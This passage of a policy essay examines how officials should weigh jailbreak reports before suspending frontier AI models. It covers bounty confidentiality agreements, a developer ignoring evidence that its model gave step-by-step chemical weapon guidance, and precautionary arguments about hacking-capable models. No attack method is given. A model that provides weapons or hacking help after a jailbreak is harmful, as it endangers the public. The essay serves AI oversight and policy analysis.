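Their article also notes that most company programmes that pay for jailbreak reports require researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, which can stop them from telling the government. Officials might therefore act on a rival's phone call without seeing better evidence in the developer's files. Such agreements should let researchers report to a government testing body. Anthropic's newer programme, for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, requires no such agreement.

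Developers sometimes ignore reports of flaws in their models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. A developer that ignores such a report has a weak claim to more notice if an agency later acts on the same flaw.

Once the developer has repaired the flaw, most of the reason for secrecy is gone. GovCon Wire's *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's statement on lifting the controls, which includes no finding about the bypass. Publishing a short finding would have helped officials and developers judge the next report.

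### The case for acting on weak evidence

The core of the precautionary argument is that officials can reverse a pause but not a successful attack on a power grid, and that conclusive proof of the danger may come only with the attack. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues, "We can’t wait until Americans are harmed to act."

Official warnings have strengthened the argument. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was offline, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* that the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expected models of this kind within months. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* describes an August letter in which more than 100 signatories warned that hospitals and technology firms could soon face AI-enabled attacks.

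These warnings are a good reason to raise L for every model with strong hacking abilities, but they provide little evidence about whether a particular report is correct. If they were enough to justify suspending Fable 5, they would also have justified suspending its closest competitors, which the government reportedly had no plan to do. And if defenders have only a limited time to prepare, taking away one of their best tools is also a risk that a precautionary policy has to take into account.

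Precaution therefore supports suspending a model for a few days on weak evidence if somebody is testing that evidence, but it gives much less support to a suspension that continues without a test. Officials could also avoid some of these decisions by preparing earlier. The *Safety and Security Framework* proposes government hazard levels for AI models and independent examiners inside the companies. An examiner who already knew a model's abilities and safeguards could check a report like Amazon's much faster than an agency that had only a phone call to start from.
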